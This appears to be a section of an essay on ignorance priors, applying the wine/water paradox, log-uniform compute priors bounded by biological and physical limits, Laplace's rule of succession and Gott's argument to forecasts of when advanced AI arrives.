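One could also argue, without a formal rule, that some variables describe the world more directly than others, and that indifference applies only to the more direct ones. Philosophers have tested this idea on a problem by the mathematician Richard von Mises. In the version in *Indifference*, a glass holds 10 cubic centimetres of wine and water, with at least 1 of each, and the problem is to find the probability that at least half of the liquid is water.

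The volume of water is between 1 and 9 cubic centimetres, so indifference over volume gives a 50% probability that at least half of the liquid is water. The ratio of wine to water is between 1/9 and 9, and at least half of the liquid is water when this ratio is 1 or less, so indifference over this ratio gives only 10%. Indifference over the ratio of water to wine gives 90%.

Unit invariance worked well for the cubes but doesn't help here. The philosopher Peter Milne pointed out that a log-uniform prior gives 50% when placed on the ratio, 27% on the volume of water and 73% on the volume of wine. Van Fraassen explains that a log-uniform prior stays log-uniform when the variable is multiplied by a constant or raised to a power. But converting the volume of water to the ratio also requires subtraction, because the wine is whatever remains of the 10 cubic centimetres.

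The same conflict arises for compute. Suppose that training runs of 10^26 FLOP have failed to produce advanced AI. One forecaster puts a log-uniform prior on the total compute required, from 10^26 to 10^41 FLOP. Another puts a log-uniform prior on the compute required beyond 10^26 FLOP, from 10^20 to 10^41 FLOP. The two ranges of total compute are practically identical, and neither forecaster has favoured any unit. Yet the first gives a 27% probability to a total requirement below 10^30 FLOP, and the second gives 10/21, or 48%.

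In *Dissolving the wine/water paradox* (2004), Mikkelson proposes solving the wine problem by treating the amounts of liquid as basic, because we can calculate the ratio from the amounts of wine and water but not the amounts from the ratio alone. On this view indifference applies to the volumes, and the answer is 50%.

Treating the volumes as basic is natural for a glass of liquid, but it assumes something about how the glass was filled, or at least about what kind of explanation would be best. A bartender who follows recipes, for example, decides on a ratio first and then pours whatever volumes it requires. Burock (2005), in *Indifference, Sample Space, and the Wine/Water Paradox*, replied to Mikkelson that the problem has several other solutions. In Burock's view, an event has no meaningful probability until the *sample space*, the set of possible outcomes to which it belongs, is specified.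 If he is right, the forecaster again has to supply a missing part of the problem, in this case the sample space, before applying any rule.

Even if Mikkelson is right about the glass, the same reasoning gives an unbelievable answer for compute. The closest equivalent of volume is the number of operations, since operations add up as volumes do, and a flat density over them gives a probability of one in a hundred billion that 10^30 FLOP is enough. A forecaster might answer that compute is not basic either, because it depends on the size of the model and the amount of data. But if each of these has a flat density over half of the fifteen orders of magnitude, the probability is still less than one in ten billion. To get a believable answer, the forecaster has to use the logarithms of these quantities. The logarithm of a model's size isn't more fundamental than its size, so the reason for preferring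 it must be some belief about how such quantities vary, such as that they tend to differ by factors rather than by fixed amounts.

### Priors as conventions

Jeffreys came to expect less of his rules. In 1931 he wrote that a given set of data gives any proposition exactly one probability, and that anyone who assigns a different one is wrong. By 1955, as Kass and Wasserman recount, he allowed that many methods might be equally good, in which case scientists could choose between them by international agreement, as they do with units of measurement. When the statistician L. J. Savage remarked that nobody had defined "know nothing" precisely, Jeffreys asked who needed a definition.

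Most statisticians had moved in the same direction by the time of Kass and Wasserman's survey. Kass and Wasserman found that recent authors rarely claimed that any prior truly represented ignorance, and they compared the standard priors to the default settings of a computer program. Jaynes still wanted a way to turn prior information into a unique prior. *Ignorance priors and transformation groups* (2012), a chapter of his posthumously published textbook, calls this problem the "as yet unfinished half of probability theory".

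Default priors also have risks. Irony and Singpurwalla (1997) asked José Bernardo, who had devised one of the leading rules, whether people who use "non-informative" priors are dishonest. He said they are not, but that too often they don't know exactly what their priors imply. Adopting 1/C by default, for example, implies that a requirement between 10^40 and 10^41 FLOP is just as likely as one between 10^26 and 10^27.

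The comparison with units is also limited, because a table is the same size whether carpenters measure in feet or metres, but the choice of prior affects the result unless there is enough evidence. Kass and Wasserman conclude that Jeffreys's general rule and its variants are reasonable choices for large samples, where most standard priors lead to nearly the same result. For small samples, they write, "it is dangerous to put faith in any 'default' solution".

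The compute requirement is a single number, and the only direct evidence about it is a list of training runs that were too small, so the sample is about as small as it could be. Kass and Wasserman also warn against assuming that cutting off an improper prior at distant limits makes it safe. When the data provide little information, the answer can depend heavily on where the limits are.

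## The log-uniform prior over training compute and its bounds

Forecasters can use the log-uniform prior without accepting a formal rule. Some treat it as a rule of thumb for unknown quantities, good enough for a first guess that better evidence can correct. One of them defended it this way in the comments on *Reply to Eliezer on Biological Anchors*, in an argument about whether a huge estimate of the compute requirement gives any information about much smaller ones.

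### An even bet at 10^33

In Yudkowsky's dialogue, the estimate of the computation that evolution performed in producing human brains is 10^43 operations. Yudkowsky thought this estimate was irrelevant, and one commenter (hereafter "the critic") saw no way to connect it to a date.

Another commenter replied with a thought experiment in which every nation bans AI experiments that use more than 10 times the compute of the largest existing system. Someone then proves that 100 times that system's compute would be enough for human-level AI. The proof should shorten everyone's timelines even though the ban rules out the larger experiment, because 10 times may then be enough too, perhaps after another decade of research. An upper limit on the compute needed can therefore matter even if nobody ever uses that much.

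The critic answered that a factor of ten is a special case, because programmers often find ways to cut an algorithm's compute by that much but almost never by a factor of ten billion. Savings of that size come from a different kind of algorithm, and you can infer little about its compute needs from those of the old one. On this view, an estimate that brute-force evolution takes 10^43 operations is no more informative about a method that takes 10^30 than an estimate that evolution takes 10^70.

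The defender of the log-uniform prior replied that the probabilities would change by a factor of two. If about twenty orders of magnitude separate current systems from the upper limit, a typical order of magnitude gets 5%. If forty do, it gets 2.5%. The defender also agreed that if 10^43 FLOP would be enough for some task and 10^23 would not, it is an even bet, before any other evidence, whether 10^33 would be, since ten of the twenty orders of magnitude lie below 10^33. By the same reasoning, the next four orders of magnitude, up to 10^27 FLOP, get 20%. The defender thought this a fair first estimate for someone who took nothing else into account, and better than the estimates of most communities that discuss AI.

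The critic had put the same pattern in terms of square roots. If a known method needs Y times as much computation as we have, the pattern gives a 50% chance that some other method needs at most √Y times as much. In the example, Y is 10^20 and √Y is 10^10. The critic found this wild because computer scientists know the minimum computation needed for some simple tasks, and those minimums don't follow any such rule.

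Sorting a list is a useful test of the square-root rule. For a list of 10^20 items, comparing every item with every other takes nearly 10^40 comparisons, while looking at each item once takes 10^20 steps. The rule puts the median halfway between these in orders of magnitude, at 10^30. Good sorting methods need about 7 × 10^21 comparisons, and it has been proved that no comparison-based method can do much better. The rule's median is about eight orders of magnitude too high, but it would have been correct to infer from the slow method that a much faster one might exist.

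The defender would not count this as a refutation, since a first guess only has to be reasonable for someone who doesn't yet know the answer. The defender was thinking mainly of traditional problems, such as graph problems, with inputs large enough to require this much computation. For those problems, reductions like the one from 10^40 to 10^30 seemed routine, and the running time of one algorithm was often a useful guide to that of a very different one. The same seemed true of machine learning, though the defender had much less data about it.

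If that is right, the log-uniform prior has some empirical support. But neither commenter counted cases, so "routine" is one person's impression. A forecaster who relies on it is also drawing an analogy between AI and past algorithms, though not a biological one.

The critic also asked which method the 20% applied to. Brute-force evolution has almost no chance of producing AGI with 10^27 FLOP. Large neural networks might have a chance, but the evolutionary limit does not apply to them, because their performance could level off and never reach AGI at any size. The defender's answer was that the rule concerns the unknown number, whatever method lies behind it. It would serve equally well for the best that anyone could do with a week and some duct tape, or for the mass of a random object in the universe. (Small objects vastly outnumber large ones, so anyone who knows even that much should prefer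 a different prior for the mass.)

The definition of the compute requirement supports the defender on this point. If evolution's method would work with 10^43 FLOP, the requirement can't be higher, even if neural networks never lead to advanced AI. But this only sets the distribution's upper bound. Evolution's method gives no reason to spread the probability below 10^43 FLOP evenly over orders of magnitude.

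### Where the defender departs from the rule

The defender did not apply the log-uniform prior to every number. Suppose that 2^(2^100) FLOP would be enough for some task and 2^(2^10) would not. A log-uniform prior spreads probability evenly over the exponents between 2^10 and 2^100. The midpoint of that range is almost exactly 2^99, so the median requirement is about 2^(2^99) FLOP. The defender would guess something nearer 2^(2^50). The log-log prior gives a similar median, 2^(2^55), because 55 is halfway between 10 and 100.

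A second departure came up when the critic compared two increases in the size of a neural network. The critic said that if a network with 10^11 parameters isn't AGI, one with 10^16 might well be, but if a network with 10^26 isn't, going to 10^31 is much less likely to help. The defender remarked that any unknown number is much more likely to lie between 10^11 and 10^16 than between 10^26 and 10^31, just as it is more likely to lie between 11 and 16 than between 26 and 31. Under a log-uniform prior, the two ranges are equally likely because each spans five orders of magnitude. Under a log-log prior, the lower range is about 2.1 times as likely, since log(16/11) is about 2.1 times log(31/26).

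The choice between these priors makes a modest difference over the range the two commenters were discussing. With limits of 10^23 and 10^43 FLOP, the log-log prior gives 26% to the next four orders of magnitude instead of 20%, and its median is 10^31.4 instead of 10^33. The defender had recommended the log-uniform prior for limits on the order of 10^20, which is roughly where the two priors agree. This is sensible, but it means that the defender chooses the variable by looking at how large the numbers are and judging what sort of quantity would produce them. A person with different experience of large numbers could switch priors at a different threshold.

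The critic's claim was about the chance of success *given* that the smaller network has failed, and neither prior captures it. With an upper limit of 10^41, a log-uniform prior gives a 17% chance that the next five orders of magnitude are enough after a failure at 10^11, and 33% after a failure at 10^26. The chance rises because the remaining probability is spread over a shrinking range. The critic expected the chance to fall, which can happen only if a good deal of probability lies beyond any such limit.

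### Five percent for each order of magnitude

A reader of Cotra's report proposed a similar calculation as the naive alternative to her six hypotheses. The reader took the computation done by evolution, about 10^41 FLOP, as a loose upper limit and divided 85% of the probability equally among the roughly seventeen orders of magnitude between the largest training runs in 2020 and that limit. Each order of magnitude gets about 5%, and the remaining 15% goes to everything else.

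The reader noticed that this prior assigns about 25% probability to the five or so orders of magnitude around Cotra's hypothesis that AI will need about as much computation as a human brain uses while learning over a lifetime. Cotra gave that hypothesis only 5%, even after multiplying the human figure by a thousand to account for what evolution builds into a newborn's brain.

The two percentages don't measure quite the same thing, because her other hypotheses also place some probability in that region. But she also had a reason to go lower. Companies in 2020 could already afford runs in the lower part of the range, and she thought they would have paid for them if the result were going to transform the economy. So she set the probability of a requirement below 10^23 FLOP to about zero and reduced the probabilities between 10^23 and 10^27 FLOP, with smaller reductions at higher values. This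 removed about 30% of the probability in the lifetime hypothesis and roughly halved her confidence in it. The 5% rule ignores evidence of this kind, which is appropriate for a rule meant for people who are ignorant of the subject.

Cotra used log-uniform distributions for one input to her forecast, the *effective horizon length*, which is roughly the amount of experience needed to tell whether a small change to a model has made it better or worse at its task. She considered anything from one second to a billion seconds (about 32 years) plausible, and every tenfold increase multiplies the compute needed for training by ten. She divided this range into short, medium and long horizons, spread the probability evenly over orders of magnitude within each, and gave the three resulting hypotheses probabilities of 20%, 30% and 15%, respectively.

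So she used an ignorance prior for the shape of the distribution within each part of the range, and her own judgment for how much probability to give each part. She based the lower end of the range on the shortest tasks on which developers already trained models. For the upper end, she chose a figure longer than the time a human ancestor needed to grow up and reproduce.

### A reason for counting in orders of magnitude

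A better argument for the log-uniform prior than ignorance is that machine learning systems tend to improve by similar amounts each time their training compute doubles. If this pattern holds and advanced AI corresponds to some unknown level of performance, each doubling has about the same chance of crossing that level.

This is why a flat density over FLOP seems so absurd. Going from 10^40 to 10^41 FLOP adds far more operations than going from 10^26 to 10^27, but there is no reason to expect it to add far more ability. The argument also requires the forecaster to know something about training, because someone who had never seen a training run would have no grounds for thinking that doublings, rather than fixed increases in the number of operations, bring similar gains.

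Even this knowledge does not fully fix the prior, because the forecaster must also choose a scale for performance. Suppose again that a model's error rate falls by about 11% with every tenfold increase in compute. On a logarithmic scale of error, these steps are equal, and indifference gives the log-uniform prior. In percentage points, each step is smaller than the one before, and indifference gave a 45% probability, instead of 27%, that the requirement is below 10^30 FLOP. A forecaster could reasonably look for the scale on which economically important abilities appear at regular intervals, and the results would be evidence about AI.

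Extending a log-uniform prior up to 10^41 FLOP is also a large extrapolation. Regular progress over the range that developers have explored is some evidence about the next few orders of magnitude, but the prior assumes the same regularity for fifteen more.

### What the upper limit does to the answer

Without limits, the log-uniform prior is improper, so it can't give a probability that any particular training run is enough. If the forecaster sets the lower limit at 10^26 FLOP and the upper limit at 10^U FLOP, each order of magnitude between them gets a probability of 1/(U − 26), and the probability that 10^30 FLOP is enough is 4/(U − 26). The table shows how both probabilities depend on the upper limit, with the log-log prior for comparison.

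| Upper limit (FLOP) | Probability per order of magnitude | Probability that 10^30 FLOP is enough | Median requirement (FLOP) | Probability that 10^30 FLOP is enough, log-log prior |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10^36 | 10% | 40% | 10^31 | 44% |
| 10^41 | 6.7% | 27% | 10^33.5 | 31% |
| 10^60 | 2.9% | 12% | 10^43 | 17% |
| 10^90 | 1.6% | 6% | 10^58 | 12% |

From the top row to the bottom row, the probability that 10^30 FLOP is enough falls more than sixfold under the log-uniform prior and nearly fourfold under the log-log prior. Within any row, the two priors differ by at most a factor of two. Someone who has already decided to count in orders of magnitude would therefore gain more from thinking about the upper limit than from arguing further about the variable.

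The lower limit matters much less, because failed training runs replace it. Suppose a forecaster started with a lower limit of 10^24 FLOP, then learned that runs of up to 10^26 FLOP had failed. The forecaster would rule out those two orders of magnitude and spread the probability evenly over the remaining orders of magnitude, which gives the same distribution as starting at 10^26 FLOP. Failed runs don't replace the upper limit in this way, because they can't show that some much larger amount of compute would have been enough.

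### A lifetime of learning and the history of evolution

Forecasters most often propose limits based on the smallest and largest of Cotra's biological figures. For a lifetime of learning, she assumed that a brain performs about 10^15 FLOP per second and that a person takes about a billion seconds (32 years) to become fully productive, which gives a total of 10^24 FLOP.

She did not regard 10^24 as a lower limit, and expected AI to need more. GPT-3 had trained on roughly a hundred lifetimes' worth of reading, and AlphaStar, a system that plays the video game *StarCraft II*, on ten thousand lifetimes of play. In a comparison of human technologies with their natural counterparts, the human products typically cost a thousand to a hundred thousand times as much to manufacture. She settled "somewhat arbitrarily" on a median a thousand times higher, at 10^27. The figure of 10^24 no longer matters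 as a lower limit for an ignorance prior, because training PaLM alone took more.

To estimate the computation done over evolution, Cotra multiplied the time since the first neurons by the rate of computation in all nervous systems at a typical moment. The first neurons appeared about 600 million years ago, or about 10^16 seconds. For most of that time, she reasoned, the average ancestor was something like a nematode, a tiny worm whose nervous system performs perhaps 10,000 FLOP per second. With about 10^21 such animals alive at once, the total is 10^25 FLOP per second, or 10^41 FLOP over the whole period.

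She thought that engineers could improve on evolution in fairly obvious ways, such as using smaller populations and selecting for intelligence more directly than survival in the wild does. But she left the exponent at 41, as "an easy fudge" to make up for other computation she might have missed, such as what early animals carried out before they had true neurons. The estimate also rests on several rough guesses.

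### Doubts about the evolutionary figure

The estimate counts only operations in nervous systems. Nuño Sempere, a forecaster, objected that anyone who reran evolution would also have to simulate the world those nervous systems respond to. Similarly, a program that learns Go has to keep track of the board as well as run its network. Nobody knows how detailed the simulated world would have to be, and Sempere thought the error could be many orders of magnitude.

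One reply was that the compute budget could also cover simulating a world. An extra 4 × 10^24 FLOP per second would add less than half to the total and provide about 10^12 FLOP per second, roughly the capacity of a good graphics card, for every ten-metre square of the Earth's surface. But if every worm needed a modest graphics card, the total would rise to about 10^48 FLOP. The person who made this calculation also thought that shortcuts might cut the original figure by six orders of magnitude, to 10^35 FLOP. The log-uniform prior gives an 18% probability that 10^30 FLOP is enough if the upper limit is 10^48 FLOP, and 44% if it is 10^35.

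In *Revisiting the Evolution Anchor in the Biological Anchors Report*, Ahuja and Schmidt hoped to extend Sempere's objection but made little progress, so they turned to a different check. They converted the energy that the Earth receives from the Sun into FLOP. The researcher Ege Erdil had done this with the Landauer limit, the least energy that physics allows for erasing one bit of information. Living things are far less efficient than that, so Ahuja and Schmidt used the rates at which the human brain and the whole human body turn energy into computation. They obtained upper limits of 6 × 10^40 and 2 × 10^40 FLOP, four to six orders of magnitude below the result from the Landauer limit.

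Both figures are slightly lower than Cotra's, and replacing hers with either would change the prior by only about a percentage point. The agreement is somewhat reassuring because this method doesn't require an estimate of the number of worms. It still relies on biology, though, since it depends on how much computation a human brain performs per joule. It also estimates only how much computation evolution performed, not whether the same amount would produce intelligence again.

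Erdil had raised that problem too. Evolution may have run on a great many planets and produced general intelligence on only a few of them. Anyone who asks how likely evolution was to succeed must live on one of those few, so its success on Earth does not show that success was likely. If a run of 10^41 FLOP has only a one-in-a-billion chance of working, it takes a billion runs on average, or 10^50 FLOP, to get one success. The chance could be smaller still, so Erdil worried that there would be no useful upper limit on the compute needed.

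One answer is that a billion separate attempts, of which we see only the best, should achieve much less than a single attempt a billion times longer. The correction should therefore be smaller than a factor of a billion. Erdil agreed, but pointed out that in an infinite universe the number of attempts has no limit, so even a small correction for each could add up to any amount.

Octopuses, birds and primates became fairly intelligent along separate lines, which also suggests that once neurons existed, evolution did not need extraordinary luck to get that far. Erdil also cited a model by the economist Robin Hanson, in which life has to pass through several very improbable steps before its planet becomes uninhabitable. On planets where it succeeds, these steps tend to take similar lengths of time, and about as long as the habitable time that remains. The Earth has hundreds of millions of years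 left, whereas apes became humans in a few million, so that transition was probably not one of the improbable steps.

These arguments make an enormous correction less likely, at least for the period since neurons appeared. An improbable origin of life would not matter, since AI developers don't have to repeat it. But octopuses and birds never developed science, and Hanson's argument depends on his model of the steps. Erdil remained unsure, and a forecaster would need more confidence than Erdil had to treat 10^41 FLOP as a firm limit.

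### Whether the analogies return through the limits

A forecaster who rejects biological anchors but ends a log-uniform prior at 10^41 FLOP is still relying on one of them, the evolution anchor. The 27% in the table therefore depends partly on how common nematodes are. If the lower limit is also set at the lifetime figure, the prior resembles a suggestion in Yudkowsky's dialogue for people who insist on anchoring to biology. He suggests that they would do better to imagine a spectrum between evolution and the individual brain, both of which he considers bad anchors, and to watch how AI methods move along it.

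The forecaster can reply that an upper limit needs a much weaker analogy than a central estimate does. Karnofsky thinks it is reasonable to object to 10^43 as a median, but not to call it irrelevant. The upper limit holds if people can use computation at least as intelligently as evolution did, and evolution had no understanding of what it was doing. When a commenter objected that research and evolution search in fundamentally different ways, Karnofsky answered that one can still guess that research will need no more computation, though he admitted that such comparisons involve a lot of guesswork.

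This reply answers Yudkowsky's twenty-watt example fairly well. If someone could build a working copy of a brain using some amount of energy, that amount would be enough, however wasteful the copy was. The same commenter granted that a sufficiently detailed simulation of evolution would set a limit of this kind, but objected that the limit would be too high to help estimate dates and that nobody knows how much detail is sufficient.

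But the log-uniform prior depends more on the value of the upper limit than the existence of a limit can justify. In the table, the median is always halfway between 26 and the upper exponent, so raising the limit by ten orders of magnitude raises the median by five. That is half as much as it would rise if a forecaster put the median directly at evolution's figure. Yet learning that brute-force evolution needs ten billion times more compute than expected should hardly affect our opinion of a method that needs little compute and has nothing to do with evolution.

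This was essentially the critic's complaint in the comments. The defender correctly replied that each order of magnitude would get 2.5% instead of 5%, but in doing so conceded that the forecast depends on evolution throughout its range. This is a serious problem for anyone who chose the prior to avoid biological comparisons, though not for those who accept them, and the defender never claimed to reject them.

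Such a person could keep the limit but drop the even spread. For example, they might say only that the requirement is probably below 10^41 FLOP, and base the distribution below that on something else. That would be consistent with Yudkowsky's objection, but it would no longer be a log-uniform prior and would not give a probability for 10^30 FLOP.

### Physical limits and past training runs

The upper bound could also come from physics instead of biology. Someone in the same comments calculated the capacity of a *Matrioshka brain*, a hypothetical structure that surrounds the Sun and uses all its light for computation. With solar panels that deliver 1.87 × 10^26 watts and chips that perform six billion FLOP per joule, it could perform about 10^36 FLOP per second, or 3.5 × 10^43 FLOP in a year. A log-uniform prior from 10^26 FLOP up to that limit gives a 23% probability that 10^30 FLOP is enough.

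That result depends on how efficient the chips are. The Landauer limit at room temperature is about 3 × 10^-21 joules per bit. If one FLOP requires erasing about a thousand bits, then the same sunlight could supply about 2 × 10^51 FLOP in a year, and the probability that 10^30 FLOP is enough drops to 16%. Running the machine for a million years lowers it to 13%. All of these bounds are physical limits, and physics alone can't determine which one to use in a forecast about AI.

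The more basic problem is that physical limits restrict what anyone can compute, whereas the prior needs a limit on what AI requires. No law of physics guarantees that a given set of algorithms can produce advanced AI with the output of one star, or even a whole galaxy. A forecaster can reasonably treat all requirements above the physical limit alike, since each means that those algorithms will never be enough, but must still decide how likely that is. The size of the Sun has no bearing on that probability. The evolutionary figure has its faults, but it comes from a process that did produce intelligence.

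Existing training runs directly give only a lower limit. This limit needs no analogy, but it depends on the judgment that the systems they produced do not count as advanced AI. To get an upper limit, a forecaster has to extrapolate from the performance of those systems to the level that advanced AI requires. Cotra did this for three of her hypotheses and got central estimates from 10^31 to 10^38 FLOP, but she based the size of the final model on the human brain. Another forecaster might instead use human performance on some set of tasks. Yudkowsky's argument about energy does not apply to this approach, because it makes no claim about how brains compute, but the approach assumes that the trend continues and that the tasks are the right ones. Those assumptions may well be sound, but a forecaster with good reasons for them no longer needs an ignorance prior.

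Davidson did without an upper limit by treating each small percentage increase in compute as another attempt that might succeed, but this method needs a starting point from which to count attempts.

### If no amount of compute is enough

The algorithms of a given year might not produce advanced AI with any amount of computation. Cotra included this possibility in the 10% probability she reserved for requirements above all six of her hypotheses. She could see how someone might defend 25%, but not 50% or more. One reason was that AlphaStar took about 10^23 FLOP to train, which by her estimate is less than one second's worth of evolution. If machine learning were no more efficient than evolution, AlphaStar should be about as capable as the earliest animals with neurons, which resembled tiny jellyfish.

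She also doubted that even pessimistic experts had considered training runs nearly twenty orders of magnitude larger than anyone could afford. A commenter on *Reply to Eliezer on Biological Anchors* read her 10% as the chance that even 10^70 FLOP would not be enough with the ideas of 2020. The commenter suggested that this could happen if some essential design were impossible to find by brute force, or if developers lacked suitable data and training environments.

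A log-uniform prior can't represent the possibility that no amount of training compute is enough, because it spreads all of its probability over finite amounts. The forecaster has to set aside some probability for that possibility first and spread the rest. With limits of 10^26 and 10^41 FLOP, setting aside 10% reduces the probability that 10^30 FLOP is enough from 27% to 24%. Setting aside 25% reduces it to 20%, and setting aside 50% reduces it to 13%.

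Raising the upper limit is a poor substitute for doing this explicitly. A log-uniform prior that runs to 10^60 FLOP puts 56% of its probability above 10^41, and one that runs to 10^90 puts 77% there. A very high limit therefore implies that repeating the whole of evolution would probably not be enough. Cotra thought nobody could defend an opinion that strong, although a very high limit may look like the cautious choice for someone who claims to know nothing.

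Indifference does not settle how much probability to set aside for the possibility that no amount of compute is enough, because the answer depends on how the cases are divided. If the two cases are "some amount is enough" and "no amount is enough", each gets 50%. If each of the fifteen orders of magnitude is a separate case, "no amount is enough" gets one sixteenth, or about 6%.

Effective compute cannot represent this case either, because it counts better algorithms only as multipliers on compute, and no multiplier helps if no amount of compute is enough. Yet a new idea could make an impossible task affordable within a few years. Cotra assumed for simplicity that transformative AI will not arrive this century if the requirement exceeds that of her evolutionary hypothesis, and she called this assumption somewhat conservative. Her charts show the missing 10% of probability as an arbitrary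 hump to the right of the other hypotheses, whose location she said was irrelevant.

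## Ignorance priors over the number of years

A forecaster who can't defend an upper limit on compute could put the ignorance prior on the waiting time instead. The evidence is then only that people have tried to build advanced AI for some number of years and have not succeeded. The French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace proposed a rule for turning such a record into a probability. He illustrated it by asking how likely the sun is to rise tomorrow, given only that it has risen every day so far.

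### Laplace's rule of succession

Treat each year as a trial, like one toss of a biased coin, with the same unknown chance p of producing AGI. Laplace applied the principle of indifference to p itself, so every value between 0 and 1 is equally likely at the start. For a given p, the probability that n trials in a row fail is (1 − p)^n. After n failures the density over p is therefore proportional to (1 − p)^n, which favors small values. The probability that the next trial succeeds is the average of p under this density:

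∫ p(1 − p)^n dp ÷ ∫ (1 − p)^n dp = 1/((n + 1)(n + 2)) ÷ 1/(n + 1) = 1/(n + 2),

where both integrals run from 0 to 1. The result is the same as if the forecaster had seen one success and one failure before the first real trial, and then calculated the share of successes in the whole record.

The next trial fails with probability (n + 1)/(n + 2). If it does, the one after it fails with probability (n + 2)/(n + 3), and so on. Multiplying these fractions gives a probability of (n + 1)/(n + m + 1) that the next m trials all fail, so the probability of at least one success is m/(n + m + 1).

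Davidson (2021), in *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines*, applied the rule to AGI that would cost no more than human labor. He counted from 1956, when a conference at Dartmouth College launched AI as a field. By 2020, there had been 64 years without success. The rule then gave a 1/66 chance of success in the next year and a 16/81 chance, or about 20%, of success by 2036, sixteen years later.

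Davidson thought this 20% figure was much too high, mainly because of the probabilities the rule would have given in 1956. With no failures yet on record, it gives a 50% chance of AGI in the first year of research and a 10/11, or 91%, chance within the first ten years. The rule doesn't account for the common knowledge that ambitious research projects rarely succeed in their first year. It lowers the probability only in response to recorded failures, so the 20% still reflects some of the optimism behind the 91%.

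He also objected that the early figures depend on the length of a trial. If a trial lasts two years, the first decade contains five trials, and the chance of success in that decade falls to 5/6, or 83%. With monthly trials, it is 120/121, or 99%. The cause is the same as in the cube factory. If p is the chance of success in one year, the chance in two years is 1 − (1 − p)², and a density that is flat over p is not flat over the two-year chance.

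The length of a trial matters much less after a long run of failures. Two-year, yearly and monthly trials all give about 20% for 2036, because 64 years of evidence have ruled out the high values of p on which they differed. The evidence doesn't remove the excessive optimism in the same way, because all three priors share it.

### Letting the trials shrink

*A time-invariant version of Laplace's rule* (Sevilla and Erdil, 2022) describes two seismologists who have recorded no earthquakes for ten years and want to know the chance that the next ten will be quiet too. One treats the decade as a single trial and gets 2/3. The other treats it as ten yearly trials and gets 11/21, or 52%. As the decade is divided more finely, the answer approaches 1/2.

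The same limit exists for any period. Divide t years of failure into N trials, so that the next d years contain Nd/t trials of the same length. Laplace's rule gives the chance of success as

(Nd/t) ÷ (N + Nd/t + 1),

which approaches d/(t + d) as N grows. The length of a trial has dropped out of the formula. After 70 years without AGI, from 1956 to 2026, the chance of success in the next ten is 10/80, or 12.5%.

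Under this rule, the median remaining wait always equals the wait so far. Each further year of failure therefore moves the median date back by two years, from 2096 in 2026 to 2098 in 2027. The rule also applies equally to short and long records, so one year of failure implies a 50% chance of success in the next year, and thirty years of failure imply a 50% chance in the next thirty. Davidson finds this reasonable late in a project but not near the start, when there were already good grounds for expecting a long wait.

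The formula still contains a prior, and we can see which one by describing success as something that arrives at a constant but unknown yearly rate r. The chance of no success in t years is then e^(−rt). If every positive rate is equally likely, the chance of no success in the next d years, given none in the first t, is

∫ e^(−r(t + d)) dr ÷ ∫ e^(−rt) dr = 1/(t + d) ÷ 1/t = t/(t + d),

where the integrals run over all positive rates. So d/(t + d) comes from a flat prior over the rate. This prior is improper, and it leans heavily towards haste, since rates above a thousand successes a year get infinitely more weight than rates below that.

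A forecaster can make the prior proportional to some other power of the rate, r^(a − 1), and the chance of no success then becomes (t/(t + d))^a. If a = 1/2, the prior is proportional to r^(−1/2), and the chance of AGI in the ten years after 2026 falls from 12.5% to 6.5%. The median wait triples from 70 years to 210.

Formal rules for choosing a prior give different powers of r. Jeffreys's rule gives r^(−1/2) if the experiment counts successes over a fixed period, but 1/r if it waits for the first success. Jaynes's requirement that the unit of time should not matter also gives 1/r. With that prior, a is zero and the chance of success over any finite period is zero, because the density puts infinite weight on rates close to zero, which no number of failures can remove.

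Sevilla and Erdil started from the prior 1/r because it is unit-invariant. It works well for earthquakes in Chile, where there are past successes to count. For events that have never happened, they add one imaginary success, which turns 1/r back into a flat prior. They support this with a second derivation from a simplified form of Solomonoff induction, a theory of prediction that favors hypotheses with short computer programs. They also warn that the imaginary success makes low rates artificially unlikely, so the rule works poorly when there is reason to expect a long wait. Applied to AGI, this is the same as Davidson's first objection.

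### Gott's random moment

The astrophysicist J. Richard Gott reached the same formula without mentioning rates. He visited the Berlin Wall in 1969, when it was eight years old. He assumed that his visit came at no special point in the Wall's existence, so there was a 50% chance that it came during the middle half. At the start of that half, a quarter of the Wall's life would be over and three quarters would remain, so its future would be three times as long as its past. At the end, its future would be a third as long as its past. Gott told a friend that the Wall had a 50% chance of lasting between 2⅔ and 24 more years, and it fell 20 years later.

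In its general form, the argument gives a probability of 1/(1 + Y) that the future lasts at least Y times as long as the past. If the past is t years and Y is d/t, this probability is t/(t + d), the same as in the continuous version of Laplace's rule. A forecaster estimating in 2026 when the period without AGI will end might take this as independent support for 12.5%.

Caves (2008), in *Predicting future duration from present age*, shows that we can't give something a 50% chance of lasting as long again just because we observed it at a random moment. Roughly half of all dogs alive today are in the first half of their lives, but that doesn't give a particular fourteen-year-old dog a 50% chance of reaching 28. Once we know the dog's age, we rule out all shorter lifespans and rescale our prior over the longer ones. Having observed the dog at a random moment doesn't change the estimate any further.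 Caves offered Gott a bet of $1,000 on each of six dogs over ten years old, at two to one in Gott's favor, that it would not live to twice its age. Gott declined, saying that his rule applied only to a dog picked at random from the whole sample. By 2008 all six dogs had died.

Caves works out that Gott's formula holds for a known age only if the prior over the total duration T is proportional to 1/T². A popular derivation instead uses the log-uniform prior, 1/T, and assumes that the observer is equally likely to arrive at any point in the duration. The chance that someone arriving at a random time finds a thing in progress is proportional to how long it lasts, and Caves finds that the derivation leaves out this factor of T.

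A flat prior over the rate implies the 1/T² prior, and Sevilla and Erdil's version of Solomonoff induction uses it too, so the three arguments agree because they share a prior. The 1/T² prior is also the counterpart of the 1/C² density that came from indifference over 1/FLOP. If the upper limit is far away, the 1/C² density gives an even chance that twice the compute of the largest failed training run would be enough. The same reasoning seems more moderate for years only because doubling 70 years takes a long time.

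Caves accepts Gott's rule for phenomena with no identifiable time scale. Dogs have a time scale, their typical lifespan, and most human institutions have one that can be found with a little effort. AI research has several possible time scales, such as how long other large research programs took, and a forecaster who relies on them is no longer using an ignorance prior.

### Choosing the start date

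The formula d/(t + d) depends on t, and a very wide range of values for t is defensible. The table gives the chance of AGI in the ten years after 2026 for six start dates, under the flat prior over the rate and the r^(−1/2) prior.

| Count failures from | Reason for starting there | Years of failure by 2026 | Flat prior over the rate | r^(−1/2) prior |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50,000 years ago | Emergence of a sapient species | 50,000 | 0.02% | 0.01% |
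| 1650 | Philosophers try to represent reasoning with symbols | 376 | 2.6% | 1.3% |
| 1945 | First digital computer | 81 | 11% | 5.7% |
| 1956 | AI becomes a research field | 70 | 12.5% | 6.5% |
| 2000 | Computing power comparable to a brain's becomes affordable | 26 | 28% | 15% |
| 2012 | Deep learning takes over image recognition | 14 | 42% | 24% |

Each answer changes by a factor of about two depending on which of the two priors is used, and by a factor of about two thousand depending on the start date.

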